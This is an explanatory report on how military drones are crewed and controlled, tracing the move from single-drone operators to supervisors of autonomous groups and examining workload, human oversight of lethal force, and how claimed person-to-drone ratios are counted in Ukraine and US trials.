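# From Drone Operator to Swarm Supervisor: Military Roles, Workload and Skill

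## How drones are crewed and controlled

A military drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. People on the ground steer it, watch through its cameras and decide what it attacks, while software does a growing share of the flying. The war between Russia and Ukraine has turned small drones into a mass-produced weapon. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025.

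Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Armed forces want to reverse that proportion by replacing the operator, who directly flies or steers a drone, usually only one at a time, with a supervisor, who sets goals and limits for several autonomous drones, watches them and intervenes when needed. The control ratio is the number of drones one person is responsible for at the same time.

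### Who works one drone today

Estimates of crew size for a small attack drone range from three to six people. In Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a Ukrainian section commander describes a basic team of pilot, spotter and technician. Macaulay (2026), in *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot*, gives three to six because he includes people who guard the team. The much heavier bomber drone in Unmanned Systems Forces' *Bomber Crew Operations* has a crew of three.

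The drone manufacturer RSI Europe has published a fuller list of crew roles. A pilot flies the drone, and a navigator watches the video, directs the pilot and usually leads the team. An explosives engineer arms the drone. If a second drone has to relay the radio signal, someone must fly that too, and a mobile team needs a driver. The team also depends on a separate reconnaissance crew of two or three to find targets, so one strike by a mobile team with a relay occupies seven or eight people. RSI Europe expects each drone to need its own team until swarm technology matures, so flying six attack drones at once requires six complete teams and extra coordination above them.

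Larger aircraft have divided the work differently. In *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, US Navy researchers Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014) described the usual American crew then as three people for one aircraft. The mission commander ran the mission, requested access to controlled airspace and talked to the units that wanted the pictures. The air vehicle operator navigated and monitored the aircraft's condition, and the payload operator worked the cameras and other sensors. Mapping flights needed almost no human input once airborne, while supporting troops under fire needed a great deal, but both got the same crew, largely because commanders worried about emergencies. The researchers pointed out that one pilot in a single-seat fighter handled a wider range of missions.

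### One sortie, from request to strike

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter that its pilot steers while wearing goggles that show the view from its forward camera. Most carry an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms and fly into the target, so each can attack only once. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) is a first-hand account of this work by a former Slovak officer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas.

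A sortie starts with a request. The navigator gets the target data from the tactical operations centre, which coordinates the unit's fighting, and the team decides whether it can fly. It may decline because of bad weather, technical faults or electronic interference. The explosives engineer then mounts and connects the charge, often in the open, which can make this the most dangerous job on the team. Someone also checks the drone. About a quarter of those Jajcay handled had a fault that stopped them taking off, most often in the radio receiver or video transmitter.

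Next the team needs a clear frequency. In busy sectors, as many as a dozen teams compete for a handful of channels, and the wait can last half an hour. Flying two drones on one channel usually causes a crash. At launch, the crew hides and someone pulls out a safety pin as the drone flies up. A developer in Science at Risk's *The FPV war* attributes this precaution to earlier accidents.

Once the drone is airborne, the pilot's first task is to keep it flying. FPVs descend from racing toys, whose hobbyist users wanted agility and did not mind instability, and cannot really hover or linger. The cheap Ukrainian models that Jajcay flew had no compass or satellite receiver, so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and the navigator's spoken directions. The navigator usually has a second view from a reconnaissance drone and can say, for example, that the target is behind a certain building.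 RSI Europe's analyst says the pilot may never see the target directly and has to trust the navigator.

Finding the target, identifying it and deciding to strike are separate human tasks, but accounts differ on who performs them. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, argues that a single FPV pilot carries out the whole targeting sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) at speed and under stress. In RSI Europe's account, the navigator does much of this work. The split probably varies with a team's size and habits.

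The last seconds are the hardest to fly because, near the ground, hills and buildings cut the radio link to a pilot who may be ten kilometres away. One remedy is to climb, point the drone at the target and let inertia carry it in, though this is somewhat less precise. Someone then has to assess the result, because in about 10 percent of Jajcay's sorties the drone hit but the charge did not explode. In the best conditions, a strike took about 15 minutes from request to impact.

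By Jajcay's count, 43 percent of his team's sorties hit the intended target and detonated. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, while interference from other drones and unannounced jamming by his own side each brought down about three percent. If the missions the team declined are included, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent. These figures come from one team in one hard sector, but they fit what other operators report. Operators interviewed for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the usual success rate at 10 to 15 percent and that of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent.

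### From remote control to swarms

Jajcay's team used fully manual remote control. The pilot's hand movements are sent to the drone by radio, video comes back, and nothing on board corrects the pilot's mistakes. Many other drones reduce the pilot's workload even under remote control. The commercial Mavic quadcopter, for example, which both hobbyists and soldiers fly, stabilises itself.

A radio jammer transmits powerful energy on the frequencies that a drone uses, drowning out the pilot's commands, the returning video or the satellite signals that the drone uses to find its position. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and cover much larger areas with heavier ones. Terrain can also cut the radio link between pilot and drone. Some teams now steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which unspool behind the drone and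 cannot be jammed. The cables can snag, however, and each of these drones still needs its own operator.

In waypoint flight, a person marks points on a map and an autopilot flies from one to the next. Sibley and her colleagues wrote in 2014 that this was replacing stick-and-rudder flying in many unmanned systems. It works only while the drone can determine its position. Where jamming blocks satellite navigation, some drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Ukraine's long-range attack drones follow routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, to get round air defences. However, CSIS found that operators of one prominent type still flew the final approach mainly by hand. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights that also combine automated and manual flying. The operator marks an area, software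 plots routes that keep the group's drones from colliding, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes.

Onboard target tracking takes over at the end of the flight. CSIS watched a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot found a truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red square closed round it. One algorithm then followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone towards it. Once tracking starts, the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot, so a jammer beside the target has little effect. Tracking follows a target that a person has chosen, whereas target recognition software picks out and labels likely targets by itself.

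According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The study relies on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the navigation modules, so it is better evidence that the success rate rises than of how much it rises. A drone using autonomous navigation will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily the weak spot that a skilled pilot would aim for.

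A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and that a person tasks as a group. In the simplest swarms, each drone follows a rule that stops it attacking a target another has already taken. The Straits Times describes a Russian type with wings of different colours. The first drone attacks the most important target, the next attacks the second most important, and a drone that detects a miss by its predecessor attacks the missed target instead. If a drone merely loses sight of its predecessor, it may move ahead out of turn and cause the others to follow. More complex swarms exchange data by radio, so they need working links between drones even when they don't need one to a person.

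Three further phrases describe a person's role in the decision to use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains them using Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator monitors it and can halt the attack. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

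People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. CSIS says that a drone flying its last stretch after lock-on does so without a human in the loop, but under the directive's wording the same strike has a human in the loop because a person picked the target. The labels also do not reliably indicate what a machine can do. According to an analysis in Just Security, armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of doctrine and policy, even though the weapons could operate fully autonomously.

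### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers who study drone crews often use the psychological term "mental workload", which means the demand that a task makes on a person's limited capacity. Too much demand is called overload and too little is called underload, and both can occur in one crew at once. When a large drone circles an area of interest, the autopilot holds the circle and the air vehicle operator may have nothing to do, while the payload operator constantly moves the camera from one object to the next.

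Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A navigator has it when they spot a truck on the reconnaissance video, realise that it is carrying ammunition to a gun position, and expect it to disappear under trees within a minute. A pilot who sees only a strip of road through the goggles lacks this awareness but, in RSI Europe's account, does not need it because other members of the team supply it. A supervisor working alone has no team to rely on. Sibley and her colleagues imagine a tired operator who has not scanned the displays for nine minutes and has not read a chat message about an important target nearby.

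### Why armed forces want a different ratio

The wish to have one operator control several drones is older than the war in Ukraine. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006) summarises the work of a NATO group from seven countries that was considering a move from three operators per vehicle to one operator for three vehicles.

Ukrainians most often cite a shortage of people as the reason for giving one operator several machines. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) presents the change as an answer to that shortage, and the officers CSIS interviewed spoke of Russia's advantage in numbers. Macaulay compares a production target of around 19,000 FPVs a day with the roughly 5,000 operators Ukraine trained in 2025, and concludes that the country would need tens of thousands of specialists. The shortage is real, but its size can't be worked out from production figures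 alone, because the number of people needed depends heavily on how often each team flies. If each team of three to six flew one drone a day, 19,000 drones would occupy between 57,000 and 114,000 people. At ten a day, they would occupy a tenth as many. Official training figures also miss pilots who learned on the job, as most of those Jajcay met had done.

Massed attacks are another reason to fly drones in groups. If an enemy sends many vehicles or men forward at once, teams that each need a quarter of an hour per strike cannot stop them all. A Ukrainian National Guard operator told The Economist, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that software for flying drones in groups had worked well against assaults too fast for individual drones, though this is one user's account of one product. Attackers also want to strike many targets at once, and RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a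 commentary from a British defence institute, identifies human attention as the limiting factor in using drones in large numbers.

Jamming is a final, less direct reason to give one person more drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* warns that most drones become scrap once they lose the connection to their operator. Estimates of how often that happens differ. Macaulay writes, without giving a source, that jamming defeats about nine in ten manually flown FPVs where it is most intense, roughly three times the loss rate in Jajcay's count. Either figure is a good reason to put more autonomy on board, but a team that fits a tracking module to its FPV is still a whole team for one drone. However, software that lets a drone survive without its operator for a few minutes also frees the operator to attend to another.

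Whether a person can use that freedom well is a separate matter. How many drones can one supervisor direct before the workload becomes too great and attention fails? If software does the flying, how much of the operator's skill does the supervisor still need? And what happens to hands-on competence once few people practise it? Hands-on competence here means the ability to fly and employ a drone directly, and the understanding that comes from doing so. In 2006, Draper and colleagues already called the loss of skills the long-term problem.

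## What a supervisor does that an operator does not

The number of drones one person can direct depends on what that person has to do. Operators and supervisors divide the work with software differently, but both serve a commander, who decides that the mission should take place.

### Operator, supervisor and commander

Suppose a battalion commander wants an enemy gun battery, hidden somewhere in a wood, destroyed before dark. She assigns six drones with cameras and four with explosives, forbids strikes within 500 metres of a village, and turns to other work. She has set the purpose, the means and the rules, and she is responsible for the outcome.

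A supervisor ordered to search a wood has to turn that order into tasks for ten drones and see them through. An operator in the same battle would fly one of the ten. If the wood is empty, the supervisor may search the next one but may not attack a bridge instead, because that would be a different mission.

One person can hold two of these roles. A platoon leader with a tablet might choose the objective and also task the drones. In today's FPV teams, the navigator is closest to a supervisor, because they say where to go and what to hit while someone else flies. Unlike a swarm supervisor, however, the navigator directs a human pilot, who can question an order that makes no sense.

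Official language blurs these distinctions. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Pentagon's January announcement of a competition for drone-tasking software, refers both to a "battlefield commander" whose intent the software translates and to the "operator" whose experience the vehicles need. Either term may describe the person who tasks the vehicles, so a job title is a poor guide to the role.

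### Which control loops the person leaves

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the control of a drone into three nested loops. In each loop, a person or a computer checks what the drone is doing, compares it with what is wanted and corrects any difference.

The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable and pointed the right way. People who work in it rely on practised, almost automatic skill. The next loop is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and the avoidance of air defences and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission and payload management, in which someone watches what the sensors pick up and decides what it means for the mission. Checks on the drone's health, such as its engine and battery, span all three loops, and a busy person gets to them last.

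The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since an aircraft must be under control to follow a route. Flying by hand also leaves little attention for the route or the mission. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, a large American drone, to crews who got these priorities wrong.

The pilot in Jajcay's FPV team worked in the flight control loop, while the navigator handled much of the navigation and mission loops. Someone who flies a drone by waypoints leaves flight control to the autopilot but still draws the route. A supervisor also leaves navigation to software, apart from setting boundaries, and works in a single mission loop for the whole group. Software runs separate flight control and navigation loops for each drone.

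In every multi-vehicle experiment that Cummings and colleagues compared, software handled the innermost control loop, flight control. People handled more vehicles as software took over more of the navigation and offered more help with mission decisions. The comparison is rough, because all the experiments took place in simulators and the researchers estimated each system's degree of automation afterwards. Still, it suggests that operators must hand flight control to software before they can supervise a group. The researchers considered the obstacle to doing so more cultural than technical. Autopilots were already available for every military drone, but some organisations insisted that a person fly the aircraft.

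In 2007 they also thought that the outermost loop needed judgement and experience that automation generally could not supply. Supervisors now have software that does some of this work, such as recognising targets or drafting mission plans, so even this loop is partly automated.

### Five functions, applied to ten drones

In supervisory control, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan described it, a person intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer controls the machinery. His 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing (he calls it teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. The search for the gun battery involves all five.

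Before launch, the supervisor plans which part of the wood to search first, how many camera drones to hold back for a second look, and what each drone should do if jamming cuts its link. The supervisor therefore needs to know something about the software's weaknesses. If it often misses guns under camouflage nets, the plan should include a lower pass over likely hiding places.

Instructing means putting the plan into a form the software can execute. The supervisor enters the search boundary, the area around the village where strikes are forbidden, the priority order of targets, and the actions that need approval.

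Supervisors spend most of the flight monitoring the condition of the drones and the progress of the mission. The workload depends heavily on the display. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military drone operators to check the health of five simulated aircraft. The screen could show only one aircraft's data at a time, and the operators compared 13 readings with a paper checklist. Checking each aircraft took about five minutes, so checking all five would take about 25, and a fault could go unseen for most of that time. The researchers then added orange and red fault warnings to the display, along with graphs of how readings changed over time.

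Porat and colleagues concluded from their whole series of studies that an experienced person could "supervise" up to 15 drones with moderate automation but "control" only three. They use "supervise" to mean monitoring the drones' health and "control" to mean managing the mission and the sensors. The figure of 15 therefore applies to only part of the supervisor's job in the gun-battery search.

A supervisor can intervene slightly, for example by moving a search boundary. If a camera drone keeps circling a barn because its software has misidentified farm machinery as a gun, the supervisor can reject the detection and send the drone on. More drastically, the supervisor can recall a drone, cancel an attack or take manual control.

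The supervisor learns largely after the mission. If three drones lost contact behind the same ridge, the supervisor can place a relay there next time. If most false alarms came from farm trailers, someone can adjust the software or warn the next shift. Jajcay's tally of what stopped his team's drones served the same purpose. Operators also plan and learn, but the two jobs differ most while the drones are in the air, when an operator steers continuously and a supervisor mainly watches for a reason to act.

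### Four ways to give an order

The supervisor can order a search of the wood in several ways, and the software has to fill in whatever details the order leaves out.

The most explicit way to give orders is to task each drone separately, sending drone 3 to the northern corner and drone 4 along the track. The supervisor decides which drone does what and where, while the software handles the flying and perhaps chooses the exact route. Such an order leaves little doubt about its meaning, though the supervisor can still pick the wrong drone or forget one. The main drawback is the workload, since ten drones need ten orders, and perhaps ten more when the plan changes. Naming several drones in one order saves some of that work. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes an example from the Pentagon's guidance to companies,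 "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". To carry out that order, the software has to work out each drone's place in a slanting line.

A play is a prepared procedure that the supervisor calls by name, as a sports team calls a rehearsed move. For a play called "surround and search", the supervisor would specify which wood to search and perhaps how many drones to use. The software would choose which drone takes which side, in what order they arrive and how far apart they stay. Problems arise when the supervisor misremembers how the play works, or when its designers assumed conditions that don't hold, such as working radio links between the drones.

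Plays can be used alongside more direct methods of control. Porat and colleagues describe an experimental control station, built by another research team, that let pilots switch between four modes ranging from manual control to plays. The results were promising, but participants wanted more flexibility, including the use of several modes within a single task.

A supervisor can also mark an area on a map and set priorities. In the Ukrainian cargo flights described earlier, a person marks the area and software plots the routes. In the gun-battery search, the software would also decide how to divide the wood among the six camera drones. Boundaries and rankings are easy to set but can be ambiguous. A forbidden zone round the village might rule out strikes only, or overflight as well. If guns rank above trucks, the software might send every strike drone after a possible gun while an ammunition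 truck in plain view drives away.

The least explicit way to instruct a swarm is to state the intent in ordinary language, such as "Find the guns in that wood, keep away from the village and hit them before they move." The supervisor specifies a result and some limits, and the software has to work out the rest, including which wood is meant, how far "away" is, and whether "before they move" justifies attacking after a single uncertain sighting. A human subordinate would settle such points using training and common sense, or ask.

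Another order in the guidance that Breaking Defense quotes tells vehicles to hold position, save battery power and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The line is a fixed place on a map, but someone or something has to decide what counts as a threat. If the software decides, anyone who gives this short and apparently clear order is leaving a tactical judgement to it.

Speech still has practical advantages. Breaking Defense points out that most people talk faster than they type, and that soldiers in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. But battlefield noise makes speech harder to recognise, and even a correctly recognised sentence can be ambiguous. As one safeguard, the software can show its plan before carrying it out. The American company Scout AI (2026) describes a demonstration in which its software turned a commander's stated objective into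 a plan for a ground vehicle and several drones, then submitted the plan for approval. This is the company's account of its own filmed demonstration, so it is better evidence of how the software is meant to work than of how often it misreads an order.

### Management by consent and by exception

A supervisor also needs to decide whether the software must wait for approval before acting on its proposals. Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere, the system does nothing under consent but goes ahead under exception.

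Both arrangements come from a widely used scale of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. The computer gives no help at the lowest level, and it decides and acts alone at the highest. In the simplified version that Cummings and colleagues use, consent is levels four and five, and exception is level six. The person has no part in the decision from level seven up.

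These terms resemble "in the loop" and "on the loop", but those labels describe a weapon's use of force, whereas consent and exception can apply to any action. The supervisor of the ten drones might let the software change routes by exception but require consent for every attack, so one label would not accurately describe the whole system.

Consent gives the person more influence but also more work. If each of ten drones needs one decision every two minutes, a request arrives every 12 seconds on average. Cummings and colleagues review experiments with mixed results. In one set, with up to four simulated drones, consent produced better performance, situation awareness and trust than exception. In other studies, performance under consent could drop sharply as workload rose, and exception could improve the scheduling and execution of high-level tasks. The best choice probably depends on how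 many requests arrive and how much harm a wrong action would do.

A veto works as a safeguard only if the person can understand the proposal and object before time runs out. During the American-led invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system gave its crews about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training in a very complex system.

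Jamming increases the difference between the two arrangements. When a drone that needs consent loses its link, it cannot get approval, so it has to wait or follow a fallback instruction. A drone managed by exception may carry on because no objection can reach it, unless its designers have made it treat a lost link as a veto. If it does carry on, it is acting without human control, even though someone at a screen still appears to be in charge.

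### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's main public effort to build this kind of tasking software is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, opened it on 13 January 2026 together with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

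The Defense Innovation Unit announced that it aims to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that many types of vehicle can carry out. DAWG's director at the time, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities rather than click through menus. He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement sets no target for the number of vehicles per person.

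The guidance to companies is more specific about lost links. It calls for software that keeps working when communications come and go, and that shows people realistically what they can still influence, "preventing false assumptions of control". Suppose jamming cuts off four of the ten drones searching the wood. If the map still shows them at their last reported positions, the supervisor may believe an order to stop would reach them. A good display would mark them as out of contact and show what they are likely to do next.

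The competition was meant to move fast. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and, according to Breaking Defense, those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being notified. Harder stages, called sprints, would follow over six months, and a company that failed one would be eliminated.

Several companies that entered the contest are better known for general-purpose AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder reported that several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation. But translating an order as vague as "keep away from the village" takes some judgement. Google withdrew on 11 February, after its submission had succeeded,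 and Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) says the decision followed an internal ethics review.

During the year, a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems assumed oversight of DIU and DAWG. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a future Autonomous Warfare Command and an interim effort, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it. According to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), he also promised new military job categories and career paths for people who work with autonomous systems.

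On 19 November the department announced that the Orchestrator had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes a program that "enables a single operator to direct a mixed fleet". That is the software's purpose, but no published result yet shows that the software achieves it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced workload and could integrate different vehicles. Neither account gives a number of vehicles per person, a workload score or a rate of misunderstood orders. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

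On 8 January, five days before the competition opened, the Pentagon ran a small test under a separate effort called Swarm Forge. A lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The two accounts seem to disagree about whether the drone or the operator chose the targets, but they may describe different steps of the same attack.

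### Borderline cases

Some jobs fall between operator and supervisor. The same person can change roles within a minute, so it helps to treat the role as a relationship between one person and one drone at a given moment.

A pilot who steers a drone to the area, finds a target and lets the drone finish the attack is an operator with an automatic aid for the last stretch. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the American company Neros. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its Archer model can "fly itself to an operator-selected target". After lock-on, the software takes over flight control and navigation. A pilot who still has a link and can call off the attack is briefly supervising one drone, but a pilot who has lost the link can no longer supervise it. The job changes more if drones reach the area by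 themselves and the same person picks targets for one after another. That person is a supervisor, because the software handles almost all of the flight control and navigation.

A supervisor who takes manual control of one drone becomes its operator. Suppose a camera drone in the gun-battery search has to look under a bridge where the software can't navigate, and the supervisor flies it there by hand. The supervisor is still responsible for the other nine drones but has little attention to spare for them, so they need to hold their positions, continue under limits set beforehand, or be handed to a colleague.

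The last case is a person who only launches a preplanned salvo. A hundred drones may take off at one command and follow stored routes, as they do in a light show. Whoever chose the targets and routes did the planning and instructing, perhaps days earlier and elsewhere. A person at the launch point who can't track the drones' progress or change what they do is a launcher, neither an operator nor a supervisor.

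One-way weapons can still have a supervisor. Cummings and colleagues include an experiment in which people managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the people worked only in the mission loop. Fast one-way weapons leave little time or fuel for anything beyond high-level direction, but a supervisor can change a missile's task after launch, which is not possible with a fixed salvo.

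## What a ratio of one person to many drones counts

A person who launches a preplanned salvo of 100 drones could claim a ratio of one to 100, and so could a supervisor who directs 100 drones through a changing battle. The word "swarm" doesn't distinguish the two cases. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian military news site, says people routinely misapply it to Russia's mass launches of Shahed long-range attack drones. Anyone comparing two claimed ratios has to find out which drones and people each one counts.

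### Five counts from one mission

Suppose a platoon has to watch a river crossing for two hours at night and stop any vehicles that try to use it. One supervisor has 24 drones, 16 with cameras and eight with explosives. The platoon keeps four camera drones in the air at a time. Each can fly for half an hour, so the platoon replaces all four three times and uses all 16.

After an hour, a column of trucks arrives. The supervisor sends up six attack drones to circle near the crossing and keeps two in reserve. At the busiest moment, three attack drones are diving at trucks the supervisor picked. A fourth is waiting for approval because its target might be an ambulance. One camera drone has followed a truck to the edge of its search area and cannot go further without permission.

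Six other people make this possible. A planner prepared the mission, an analyst studies the video, two people launch drones and change batteries, an explosives engineer arms the attack drones, and a technician repairs faults.

| What someone might count | Drones per supervisor | Drones per member of the seven-person team |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned for the mission | 24 | 3.4 |
| Launched during the two hours | 22 | 3.1 |
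| Airborne at the busiest moment | 10 | 1.4 |
| Attacking at that moment | 3 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for a decision at that moment | 2 | 0.3 |

A press officer could truthfully announce any of these numbers. The count of ten airborne drones is closest to the control ratio, because the supervisor is responsible for all of them at once, while a drone in its box needs no supervision. The number of drones waiting for a decision is a better measure of how busy the supervisor is, but it changes from minute to minute.

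The number of drones attacking at once can overstate or understate the supervisor's workload. One person cannot manage three simultaneous attacks if they have to steer each dive. If software flies the last stretch, 30 dives may take no more of the supervisor's time than three, but only because the supervisor no longer deals with each drone individually.

### Ukrainian systems in combat

Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, has the fullest public record of combat use. In the version The Straits Times describes, one person controls a scout drone and two bombers. The person finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. Swarmer calls this person an operator, though most of the job is supervision.

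Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, also gives three drones as the usual number. It says some units have launched eight at once, and that Swarmer had tested groups of up to 25 and was preparing to test 100. The figure of 25 therefore comes from a trial, and is about eight times the size of an ordinary mission.

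Counting the rest of the control crew changes the ratio again. According to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), the software cuts the crew from nine people to three: a mission planner, a navigator and a drone operator. Aeronaut Media says the nine people used to control three drones. If so, the new crew has one person for each drone, even though one member controls all three. The old crew had three people for each drone.

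It is hard to tell how often troops use the software to fly several drones together. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One that front-line users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with it, but that total does not show how many drones flew in each. An officer in Ukrainska Pravda's account said his unit had used it more than 100 times. DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later to attack troops, vehicles and infrastructure.

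In *Sci-fi or battlefield reality*, an AFP article in The Standard, Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, dates the first combat use to April 2024 and describes two ways of working. In one, operators choose the targets and the drones attack by themselves. In the other, the drones fly themselves to the area and human pilots then take over to attack. A unit that works the second way can have many drones in the air per person during the approach, but every attack still occupies a pilot.

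FPV drones equipped with Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, navigate on their own to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator identifies a target and orders a strike. The company calls Pasika a "cheat code" for operators, which is a claim about skill and training. A National Guard operator praised its performance against massed assaults, but The Straits Times doesn't report how many drones were involved, so his account doesn't support any particular ratio.

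Mukhina reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian National Guard unit that flies heavy bombers, uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot. The targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch point, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, and a mass raid would otherwise need a pilot for every aircraft. Five bombers may be in the air, but the pilot connects to one at a time, for a few minutes, to line up its strike. The method therefore depends on the bombers not all arriving together.

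The Ukrainian cargo flights described earlier work in a similar way. All the drones appear in one interface, and the operator switches between them with a click. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator handled or how many people were involved. The extra deliveries could have come from better software, more drones, more crews or better weather.

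Others in the field are more cautious than Swarmer. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, called them "totally overhyped", although his company promotes its own approach to autonomy. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, the nearest thing to an outside check, finds that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to some extent, but that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

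These judgements are compatible with Swarmer's record if "swarm" means something more ambitious than a scout and two bombers. RUSI means groups that react to new situations by themselves. The public evidence supports regular combat use of small groups, usually of about three drones, and some use of groups of five to eight. It does not show one person directing dozens of drones in combat.

Reports of larger or earlier attacks don't change this. A Straits Times article credits Israel with the first combat swarm, which searched for rocket teams in Gaza in 2021, but gives no ratio and says it is unclear how the drones communicated. The article also cites Russian commentators who described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front on 13 March 2026. Swarms may have taken part, but several hundred individual pilots could also have flown those drones.

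### Tests and displays

A ratio of one to three can describe tasks of very different difficulty. *ONE MAN, MANY ROBOTS*, an undated article on Military.com, describes a test in the California desert in which one pilot flew three 200-pound robotic aircraft at once through fairly basic manoeuvres. The live-fire test in Florida in January 2026 had the same ratio but a much harder task. According to Auterion, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets with armour-piercing warheads. The company's Nemyx software, which runs on each drone, let them coordinate.

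This was probably the Swarm Forge strike described earlier, although the published dates differ by five days. If so, four drones were in the air, because the Pentagon's account includes a lead drone in addition to the three that attacked.

Accounts also differ on who ran the test. Auterion's statement says that American service members "observed" it, but Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* says that they conducted it. This matters because an engineer who helped build the software may be able to manage drones that an ordinary soldier could not. Janes, a defence information company, attributes the result to Auterion and adds no measurement of its own. Three hits on a test range are weak evidence for Auterion's conclusion that one soldier can now deliver the combat power of an entire formation.

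CHIP, a Polish technology site, reported in February that Auterion expected its Nemyx software to be used in combat in Ukraine within months. In April, a company representative told Janes that thousands of planned drones would be able to run the software. Neither statement shows that troops have yet used it to control a group of drones in battle. CHIP also reports that each drone continues its task even after losing all contact with the operator, so jamming could cut the number a supervisor can direct from three to none.

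An earlier Nemyx demonstration involved more drones, but the number of operators is unknown, so we can't calculate a control ratio. In Munich in December 2025, eight FPVs and two fixed-wing drones from three manufacturers flew as one group. DroneXL (2025) says only that "human operators" guided them. Militarnyi's *Nemyx System Tested in Germany* adds that the drones struck two model tanks at the same time.

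The highest numbers come from state media. Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) says that the state corporation Rostec has tested a system that lets one operator control up to ten drones. The first drone to detect a target sends the target's position to the others, and they strike together. China's state broadcaster made a much larger claim in March 2026, when it presented Atlas as a swarm controlled by one person.

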